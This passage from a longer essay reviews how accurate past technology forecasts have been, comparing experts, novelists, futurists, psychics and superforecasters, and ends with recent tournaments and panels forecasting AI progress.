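By 1995, surveys could ask people what they were already doing. A national survey published that year by the forerunner of the Pew Research Center found that email was the only online feature people used regularly, and that 8 percent of online users had bought anything online in the previous month. Of those who used email for personal reasons, 59 percent said it made them communicate more often with family and friends (65 percent of women and 56 percent of men). At least in its early years, then, the home computer had the opposite effect to the one the women in Montreal had feared.

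Even in the 1990s, people could mislead researchers about equipment they had not lived with. HDTV Magazine's *HDTV Origins* reproduces an announcement that a telephone poll of 1,000 people in the fall of 1996 had found that consumers preferred to get the internet through a television set. The announcement quotes the head of WebTV Networks, which sold a box for doing that. WebTV had about a million subscribers at its peak, but most households went online with a personal computer.

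### Many forecasts, a few famous hits

People remember Forster's and Leinster's stories as forecasts because the internet arrived, while thousands of other stories about the future are forgotten. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction puts the ratio at a dozen wrong predictions for every correct one. This is a figure of speech, not a count, but even a rough ratio like this makes the successes look less impressive.

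A large group that is usually wrong can produce more famous successes than a small group that is often right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts make 200 forecasts about computers and outsiders make 10,000. One in 20 of the correct forecasts later becomes famous, whoever made it. One in 10 of the experts' failed forecasts also becomes famous, but only one in 1,000 of the outsiders', because readers find an expert's mistake funnier than a forgotten novelist's.

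| Invented example | Experts | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made | 200 | 10,000 |
| Share that came true | 40% | 2% |
| Came true | 80 | 200 |
| Failed | 120 | 9,800 |
| Famous successes | 4 | 10 |
| Famous failures | 12 | about 10 |
| Successes as a share of famous forecasts | 25% | about 50% |

In this example, an expert's forecast is 20 times as likely to come true as an outsider's. But a reader who knows only the famous forecasts will find more than twice as many successes by outsiders as by experts, and will conclude that outsiders are right half the time and experts a quarter of the time.

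The size of the outsider group is enough to give it more famous successes, even if people treat everyone's forecasts alike. People's fondness for expert blunders reverses the apparent success rates. If failures, like successes, became famous at a rate of one in 20 for both groups, the famous forecasts would include 6 failures by experts and 490 by outsiders, and would show the true success rates of 40 percent for experts and 2 percent for outsiders.

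Clarke alone made so many predictions that an editor could select ones that make him look like either a prophet or a crank, and the clips from 1964 that leave out the apes make him look slightly more like a prophet. Researchers have since avoided this problem by collecting the forecasts of Clarke and two other science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, before scoring them.

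## When old forecasts are scored systematically, do experts beat non-experts?

Experts did slightly better than non-experts in some studies and no better in others. In nearly all of these studies, though, the two groups predicted different things, so the scores are poor evidence of who had more foresight. There is clearer evidence that forecasters were more accurate about what machines would be able to do than about the effects on people, and more accurate about computers than about most other technologies.

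### Fifty years of American predictions

The historian George Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what had happened since. *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980) reports that the sample contained 1,556 published predictions. Some were about technological changes and others about the effects of those changes.

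Wise found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Wise concluded that it made little difference which expert made a prediction, or whether an expert made it at all. People who predicted no change did about as well as people who predicted change.

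Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, describes Wise's study differently, as one of three in which experts did slightly better. In his account, people with experience in the relevant field seemed to have a small advantage. The two accounts conflict on whether there was an advantage, but any advantage was small in both.

Armstrong theorized that forecasters need a little expertise, but that more adds almost nothing to their accuracy. In one study he cites, trainees predicted how clients would fill out personality tests as well as psychologists with doctorates did, and both groups beat undergraduates. He advised, "Don't hire the best expert, hire the cheapest expert." Most of his evidence came from psychology, medicine, finance and sport, so it is unclear how much expertise a forecast about computers would need.

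Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technological changes themselves. This finding is more relevant to the social uses of computers, because effects, though not quite the same as uses, also depend on what people choose to do. For example, people use the telephone to call friends, and one effect is that they write fewer letters.

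The difference may arise partly because a forecast about a machine's effects fails automatically if the machine never arrives or hardly anyone buys it, as happened to William Ogburn's forecast about family airplanes and the birth rate. Some forecasts may therefore have failed because forecasters misjudged capability or adoption. To measure how well people understood the effects, a scorer would have to count only forecasts about machines that came into use.

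In Wise's data, accuracy varied widely by subject. O'Reilly's *12.4 Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a section of a textbook on technology forecasting, reports the results for 18 areas. Housing scored lowest, with 4 of 22 forecasts right (18 percent), and new materials scored highest, with 14 of 18 (78 percent). The median area scored 45 percent, and half of the areas fell between 38 and 51 percent. If experts had written mostly about housing and non-experts mostly about materials, the non-experts would have looked much more accurate even if both groups had equal foresight.

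The textbook calls these results "much better than chance", but the success rate expected by chance is hard to define. A coin toss has two outcomes, while a person predicting the home of the future can choose among thousands of possible inventions. The odds also depend on how specific the prediction is, since a prediction of stronger alloys is almost sure to be right but one that names a particular alloy and a year is almost sure to be wrong.

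Wise's sample also ends before the first electronic computers. The textbook lists computers among the 18 areas, but a forecaster in 1940 could have been thinking only of calculating machines and punched-card equipment.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1998, Krugman checked a list of 100 innovations from *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who had considered them very likely by the end of the century. Kahn had become known as a nuclear strategist at RAND.

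Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges mark the same list. Muehlhauser (2016) says in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the judges had experience in a range of scientific fields and worked independently. Each judge marked every forecast as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower.

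Under that rule, a forecast can fail even when most judges think it came true. If seven judges mark it "Okay" and one marks it "Not Yet", the average is 17 divided by 8, or 2.125, so it fails. It passes only if one of the seven is impressed enough to give it a "Bingo" instead. The scale therefore mixes whether something happened with how remarkable the prediction was.

About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. Albright then sorted them into nine fields, including defense, aerospace, materials and health. About 80 percent of the computer and communication forecasts were correct, while no other field had much more than half correct.

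Muehlhauser lists the four forecasts with the best marks, and three belong to that successful field: cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses; "pervasive business use of computers"; and satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers. The first and third are capability forecasts, and the second is a fairly safe adoption forecast, since businesses already had thousands of computers. None of the three describes anything people would do with the technology that they were not already doing in 1967.

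Kahn and Wiener predicted some uses. Roughly a dozen of their 100 items plainly concern computers or communication, and three or four of those name an activity. They expected computers to help with translation, teaching and medical diagnosis, and people to take lessons at home by video and computer. They also expected home computers to run the household and communicate with the outside world. By 2000 home computers communicated with the outside world but hardly ever ran the household, so a judge who had to mark the whole item right or wrong could reasonably have chosen either. The 80 percent score mainly reflects predictions about what the machines would do and how far they would spread.

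Albright attributed the success to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper, and continued to do so for decades. Moore had published his forecast about chips in 1965. This explanation makes sense for capability forecasts, though Albright proposed it after seeing the scores. Some items, such as business computing, were also easy to predict, which must have helped.

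Other studies have found the same advantage for computing. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain the difference from its data. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored predictions made in the 1990s about the armed forces of 2020. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did better than forecasts about weapons and other equipment with physical effects.

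Fye and colleagues also found that, of the methods they compared, expert opinion predicted events that were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were more accurate overall. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The home computer fits this pattern, because many experts expected it but most of them got the date wrong. The study did not compare experts with non-specialists.

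Kahn and Wiener were much too confident about their list as a whole. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates that these innovations would arrive before 2000, but fewer than half did by the judges' rule. The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Muehlhauser argues that Kahn and Wiener were claiming more than that each innovation was likely. He points to the next list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That corresponds to probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. If every item on the main list was more likely than those, each must have had a probability above 83 percent.

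No one polled other people about the same 100 items in 1967, so Albright's study can't show whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than an engineer or a newspaper reader would have.

### The nonfiction of three novelists

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports a study of people who were not professional forecasters. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can predict so far ahead. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and he did not check first how well they had predicted.

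Arb's researchers looked for predictions only in the three men's nonfiction. They collected and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of that nonfiction. They marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated how far it had departed from conventional wisdom. They also noted whether it was purely about what technology could do or about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

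That last division is close to the one between capability and use. Karnofsky gives results for all predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and for those about capability alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the results for economic and cultural predictions. Like Karnofsky's percentages, the table leaves out ambiguous cases.

| Writer | All predictions correct | Capability | Economy and culture |
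|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on capability than on economic and cultural predictions, which agrees with Wise's finding about effects. The difference can't be a result of more able people choosing to write about machines, because each writer's predictions are compared with one another. The economic and cultural predictions may still have been harder. The combined figures also depend heavily on Clarke, who made more than two-thirds of the scored predictions, many of them about rockets.

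Some of the writers' successful predictions were about how people would use technology. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books", as well as to see the person they were calling. Karnofsky thought this prediction would have been impressive even if made in 2004.

The writers' combined score of 44 percent is nearly the same as Albright's figure for Kahn and Wiener and the score for the median area in Wise's study. Karnofsky noticed that people often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right. That range may reflect which predictions people find interesting more than it reflects foresight, since authors who want to be read avoid both obvious and absurd predictions. When Arb's researchers counted only the predictions that departed most from conventional wisdom, Asimov got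 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17.

These writers are also a questionable sample of non-specialists, since Asimov was a professor of biochemistry and Clarke had worked on radar. Choosing them for their fame as novelists avoids the worst of the selection problem but may not remove all of it, because a writer whose imagined future soon looked silly would have had more trouble becoming one of the Big Three.

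### One forecast, two marks

The software engineer Dan Luu scored the predictions of several futurists, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent. These scores are far below those of the three novelists, but Luu was grading different people, and graders can disagree widely even about a single sentence.

Clarke predicted that by about 2014 people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali "just as well" as from London. Arb's researchers marked this correct. Karnofsky assumes that Clarke meant a business call, which anyone in Bali with a phone could make by 2014. A stricter grader could take "just as well" literally and ask whether a lawyer or banker who moved to Bali would have kept the same clients and earned as much. In 2014, most would not have, so on that reading the prediction fails. The grade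 depends on whether Clarke was forecasting what satellites would make possible or how people would work.

Adoption forecasts are also hard to score when their terms are vague. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, The Source and CompuServe met the deadline easily. If it means most households, the forecast was about ten years too early.

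Arb's researchers changed at least one mark because of a dispute like this. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that a continental radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The researchers first marked this correct, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader, who would have marked it wrong, pointed out that no central computer flies the planes.

Ambiguous cases explain only a small part of the difference between Arb's scores and Luu's. Counting all 69 of them as failures would lower the novelists' combined score from 44 percent to 37. Luu treated vague predictions differently, and gave no percentage to forecasters whose statements were mostly too vague to check, including Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*.

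Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who grades his predictions. An article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu checked the list of predictions that the article cited and got 7 percent. Leniency about dates can't explain the gap, because Kurzweil would still score 78 percent without those 12. The two graders must have disagreed about whether most of the predicted things had happened at all.

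Karnofsky cites two other assessments, both of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999, and their results fall in between. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, but among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

People who mark their own forecasts, or those of their profession, often give high scores. The futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues were about 67 percent accurate. Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that a writer in the magazine *The Futurist* found about 80 percent of the predictions in H.G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) at least partly right. Wells, a novelist, scored far higher than Kahn and Wiener did with Albright's judges, but under a more lenient rule. Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts have received scores of about a third from Krugman, 45 percent from Albright's judges and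 49 percent from Hines, who counted only innovations that had clearly occurred by 2000. Hines found that another 25 percent had come close, so full credit for near misses would raise the score to 74 percent.

### Luu's insiders

Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them by their results, and found that all of them had poor records. For comparison, Luu added a few people remembered for predicting well. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50 percent. Luu also included the group around Bill Gates at Microsoft in its early decades. Their time frames were too vague for Luu to give them a percentage, but Luu thought they had been uncannily accurate about the general shape of the future and about which technologies would matter most.

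Luu attributes the insiders' success to their detailed knowledge of their subject and the information they got at work. They also tended to learn from their mistakes. The futurists usually applied one or two big ideas to everything and had what Luu calls a cocktail party understanding of the details.

Computer chips provide the best example. Kurzweil expected computers to improve at an ever faster rate and supported this with curves drawn through past data, without looking at the reasons for the improvement. One of the main reasons was that each generation of smaller transistors also used less power, which let manufacturers run them faster. Around 2000, however, chip engineers expected this to end soon. According to Luu, this was so well known in the industry that undergraduates discussed it in class.

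In this example, detailed knowledge improved a forecast of what the technology would be able to do. Luu praises Gates for something closer to predicting how people would use it, but uses were the weaker part of Gates's 1995 memo.

Luu acknowledges that the comparison has a serious flaw. The futurists came from an independent list, but Luu picked the insiders from memory, already knowing they had been right. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have employed thousands of people with detailed knowledge, and many of them must have made predictions that nobody remembers. The head of DEC knew the minicomputer business as well as anyone, yet he wrongly expected the personal computer to fail in offices.

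Luu's two groups also don't divide experts from non-experts. Kurzweil had invented reading machines for blind people, and Kaku is a professor of physics. Both wrote about many subjects outside their own work, and Luu's evidence counts more against doing that than against lacking technical training.

The economist Bryan Caplan had the highest score, 100 percent. He mostly bets against people who offer to wager on unlikely events, so he predicts little change and chooses which predictions to oppose. Anyone can score well by answering only easy questions. Wise found no general advantage in predicting the status quo, but the forecasters in his sample had not been choosing other people's weakest predictions to bet against.

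### Seven experts and seven psychics

Alan Tuerkheimer and the psychologist Stuart Vyse compared experts with people who had no relevant knowledge, using forecasts from *The Book of Predictions* (1981). The book's editors had asked experts in many fields and seven professional psychics what would happen and by what year. In *The Book of Predictions Fifteen Years Later* (1997), they scored all 93 of the psychics' predictions that had come due and 51 by seven of the experts. A prediction was a hit if it came true on time and a partial hit if it came true late or was only partly right.

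Of the experts' predictions, 35 percent counted as hits or partial hits, compared with 14 percent of the psychics', a statistically significant difference. (The figures for the individual experts add up to 19 successes, not the printed total of 18, which would make it 37 percent.) On hits alone, the experts got 8 of 51 (16 percent) and the psychics got 6 of 93 (6 percent), but that difference was not significant. Much of the experts' advantage therefore depends on how much credit a late or half-right prediction deserves.

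The psychics also attempted harder predictions. They made fantastic ones on every subject, including a railroad tunnel between Dallas and Chicago by 1992, while the experts made fewer and more cautious ones, mostly in their own fields. Tuerkheimer and Vyse suggest that this partly explains why the experts did better. The experts may have benefited from knowing what not to predict, which is part of expertise but differs from being better at answering a given question.

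Edmund Berkeley, the author of *Giant Brains*, was one of the seven experts. After 15 years, none of his eight predictions about the role of computers was a hit, and two were partial hits. Three other experts, the chemist Willard Libby, the engineer Eldon Byrd and Isaac Asimov, also had backgrounds in science or engineering. The four made 25 predictions in total and got one hit, apparently Byrd's forecast that the Soviets would cease to be a world power, which was unrelated to engineering.

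The remaining experts, who studied people, were the anthropologist Ashley Montagu, the sociologist Andrew Greeley, and David Snyder, the lifestyles editor of *The Futurist*. Seven of their 26 predictions were hits, or 27 percent, compared with 4 percent for the scientists and engineers. Counting partial hits, the rates were 46 percent and 28 percent. These groups are tiny, and four of the seven hits were Snyder's, so the results are weak evidence that people who study society forecast better than people who build things. Asimov got all three of his predictions wrong here, although he was right about 44 percent of the time in Arb's much larger collection.

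### Different people, different questions

Of these comparisons, only the study of personality tests that Armstrong cites had experts and non-experts predict the same things. The people in Wise's sample chose their own topics, as did the psychics and experts, and Luu's insiders wrote about software while Kaku wrote about biotechnology and physics. A difference in scores could come from the forecaster, the subject, the boldness of the claim or the number of years ahead, and these studies can't separate them. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, so a group that looked ten years ahead would tend to beat an equally able group that looked thirty years ahead.

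The direction of the error is unknown too. The scores understate experts' advantage if experts attempt harder and more exact predictions than outsiders do, but overstate it if experts keep to safe predictions to protect their reputations. Arb's researchers tried to deal with this by rating how unusual each prediction was when the author made it, but they had to judge decades later what people had once considered obvious.

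Open Philanthropy looked for studies of long-range forecasting that avoided such problems and found none. Forecasters had seldom given probabilities, so scorers could not distinguish a confident prediction from a guess. Most forecasters also had little reason to aim for accuracy, because no one had planned to check their forecasts. Tournaments, in which everyone answers the same questions before the outcome is known, avoid most of these difficulties, but few have run long enough to test forecasts ten or more years ahead.

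Effects were harder to predict than technical changes both in Wise's large sample and for each of Arb's three writers, under different scoring rules. The evidence that experts beat non-experts is weaker. Wise found almost no advantage for experts, Luu chose the successful insiders from memory, and the experts who beat the psychics had mostly answered easier questions. Experts could still have a large advantage on equally difficult questions, but these scores don't establish one.

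## What happens when experts and non-experts answer the same questions in advance?

On the same questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field have been about equally accurate overall, and both have been far more accurate than the general public. Experts came closer on artificial intelligence, while superforecasters came closer on green technology. Hardly any of the questions scored so far were about how people use a technology.

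In a forecasting tournament, the organizers write the questions, set the deadlines and recruit the participants before anyone knows the outcomes. Participants give probabilities, and the organizers score every answer, so nobody can pick out only the memorable forecasts afterward. Because the organizers choose the questions, tournaments also avoid the main weakness of the older studies, in which engineers, novelists and psychics all chose their own subjects.

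### Scoring a probability

Most tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. (Some organizers add up the gaps for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.)

Suppose somebody had asked Anna and Ben in 1995 how likely it was that more than half of American households would have a computer in 2000. Anna said 70 percent and Ben said 40 percent.

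| Forecaster | Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.7 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Ben | 0.4 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

In 2000, 51 percent of households had one, so Anna scores 0.09 and Ben scores 0.36.

Anna also does best by giving her real opinion. If she believes the chance is 70 percent and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100 percent, it rises to 0.30. If she says 50 percent, she gets 0.25 whatever happens.

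One event can't show that Anna is the better forecaster, because things with a 40 percent chance often happen. Over many questions, the score rewards two qualities, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes as calibration and resolution. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. A forecaster with good resolution gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

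For *ForecastBench* (2024), 39 superforecasters and a sample of the public each answered 20 questions from the same list of 200. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the public did worse. Someone who assigned a probability of about 72 percent to the correct answer on every question would get the same score as the superforecasters. Scores from different tournaments are not comparable, because some sets of questions are much easier than others.

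### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing experts' forecasts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock found it odd that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. By 2003 he had collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Questions typically offered three outcomes, such as a country's defense spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

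Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists predicted the future of the regions they studied not much better than random guessing would, and no better than "dilettantes". Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run Arb, the consultancy that scored the three novelists, summarize the study in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the Washington think tank IFP. They add that simple statistical models did better than the people, and that thinkers who drew on many theories consistently beat those who relied on one. Luu later made a similar complaint about futurists who applied one big idea to everything.

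Tetlock used "dilettantes" to mean people with doctorates who were answering questions outside their own area. He defined the term only in his last appendix, as Leech explained in a comment on *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), an earlier review that Leech wrote with Yagudin. Leech admitted that he had misremembered the definition himself. Tetlock found that knowing a region in depth added little to a good general knowledge of politics, much as Armstrong had argued about expertise in other fields. But undergraduates did far worse than both the experts and the dilettantes, so Tetlock did not find that anybody could do as well as an expert.

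This result may not apply to engineers. Political specialists had few steady trends to follow, while the price of computing fell for decades for reasons that chip designers understood. Engineers also find out fairly quickly whether a design works, while a specialist on the Soviet Union might wait years to learn whether a theory was right. And as IFP notes, people without training may not understand the questions in a very technical field.

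These differences are mostly in forecasts of what computers will be able to do. Whether families will want to shop from home is arguably more like a question about voters than one about transistors, so Tetlock's result may apply more to engineers' forecasts of how people will use computers, though he did not test this.

### Did amateurs beat the intelligence analysts?

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament among teams of researchers. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year it called the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters". These forecasters stayed accurate in the following years, so they had not just been lucky.

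The claim that made the top forecasters famous appeared in November 2013, when the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote, citing only an unnamed participant, that they had done about 30 percent better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret intercepts. Leech and Yagudin looked for the evidence and found an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the program at IARPA, and colleagues. Across the study's 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than a prediction market in which analysts bet on outcomes.

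This turned out to be a poor test of superforecasters against experts:

- The method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters, with only a few dozen superforecasters among them.
- The two sides combined their forecasts differently. The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result toward 0 or 100 percent, which usually improves accuracy. The analysts had only a market. When Leech and Yagudin compared market with market, the amateurs' advantage shrank to 10 percent and was not statistically significant.
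- Goldstein and colleagues compared about twenty methods and picked the winner after seeing the results. That is selection after the fact in another form, though they replied that several other methods were within 2 percent of it.
- The analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered. Christian Ruhl, who commented on the review, suggested that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the ruble.

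Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, accepted that nobody had compared superforecasters directly with analysts. They argued that superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts, because in the following year a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the method that had beaten them. That is plausible, but it combines results from two years with different questions, and the company sells superforecasters' predictions.

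The review found only one study that compared a crowd of experienced forecasters with a crowd of experts. On 217 questions about infectious disease, the forecasters were about 3 percent more accurate, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. Those experts had volunteered to make forecasts, however, so they may have been better at it than their colleagues.

Leech and Yagudin concluded that skilled forecasters had at most a small advantage over experts. They were 99 percent confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95 percent confident that those forecasters beat simple statistical models. They suspected, with only 40 percent confidence, that expertise would matter more in complex fields such as machine learning. A tournament that began three months after their review has tested some of these beliefs.

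### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or catastrophic risks in general. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments because they wanted to see whether people who disagreed could change one another's minds.

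By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the scoring, reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were nearly equally accurate. The best and worst participant groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

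Every group underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI systems in competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
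| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. That advantage looks smaller in Brier scores. If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 8.6 percent scores 0.84 and one of 2.3 percent scores 0.95. Both scores are very poor, and Brier scores improve only a little when a forecast is slightly less wrong.

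Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and they were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about the technology they work on, not only from knowing more. Bagdikian's specialists had shown the same optimism about their own devices. If AI had stalled after 2022, the experts would have looked worse than the superforecasters on all of these questions.

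Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. This counts against Leech and Yagudin's confidence that forecasters beat simple models, though the questions favored these rules because many concerned unlikely disasters that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

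The organizers had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. They found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the risks of the coming century, and the best short-term forecasters did not share a view of the distant future.

### A panel on artificial intelligence

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey the same people repeatedly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey.

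Of the 277 experts, 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in the AI industry. More than half were not technical experts, as 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy institutes. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between the four groups' answers.

Participants see exact rules for settling each question, unlike the respondents to the Elon and Pew canvassings, who reacted to statements with several parts. Part of their pay depends on accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median expert 44 minutes and the median member of the public 29, so some of the difference between groups may be due to effort.

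Experts have generally expected faster progress than the public has. In 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while the median member of the public predicted 50 percent. Experts also expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, compared with the public's 10 percent.

Most of these forecasts can't be checked for years, but they already show how much the experts disagree. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent.

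If the answer is yes, the median forecast scores 0.16, the most confident quarter of forecasts score below 0.04, and the most doubtful quarter score above 0.49. The experts differed from one another far more than the typical expert differed from the typical superforecaster. Across the panel's questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

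The panel's eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It asked about the longest software task that an AI could complete 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the groups' median answers and their opinions on how AI will affect people over the next 20 years.

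| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest such task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 73% agree | 70% agree | 49% agree |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68% agree | 51% agree | 67% agree |

The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR credited a new model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly reached the other two groups' forecasts with more than seven months left, so all three groups had probably guessed too low.

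The superforecasters, who had been the more doubtful group in 2022, now expected eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did. They also changed their minds more than the experts or the public when the panel was asked in both 2025 and 2026 how important AI will be by 2040. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Being ready to revise their opinions may explain how people without special knowledge can catch up with specialists, at least when evidence arrives every few months.

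The public also thought a serious accident or attack was less likely than the other groups did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median member of the public gave a 35 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave 62 percent and superforecasters 70 percent.

### Capability, adoption and use

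In the 2022 tournament, whether experts or superforecasters did better depended more on the subject than on whether the forecast was about capability or adoption. Experts did better on what AI would be able to do. Superforecasters did better on both the price of hydrogen, a capability forecast, and the amount of carbon dioxide captured, which is closer to an adoption forecast because it depends on how many plants companies build. One or two outcomes of each kind are too few to settle the question.

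A survey by the website AI Digest separates capability from adoption more clearly, although it did not compare experts with outsiders. At around the start of 2025, 421 people made forecasts for the end of that year. Nearly three-quarters of them reported some professional or academic experience with AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that they predicted AI systems' scores on five tests well. For example, they predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their biggest miss was on a computer security test, where they predicted 62 percent and the result was 82 percent.

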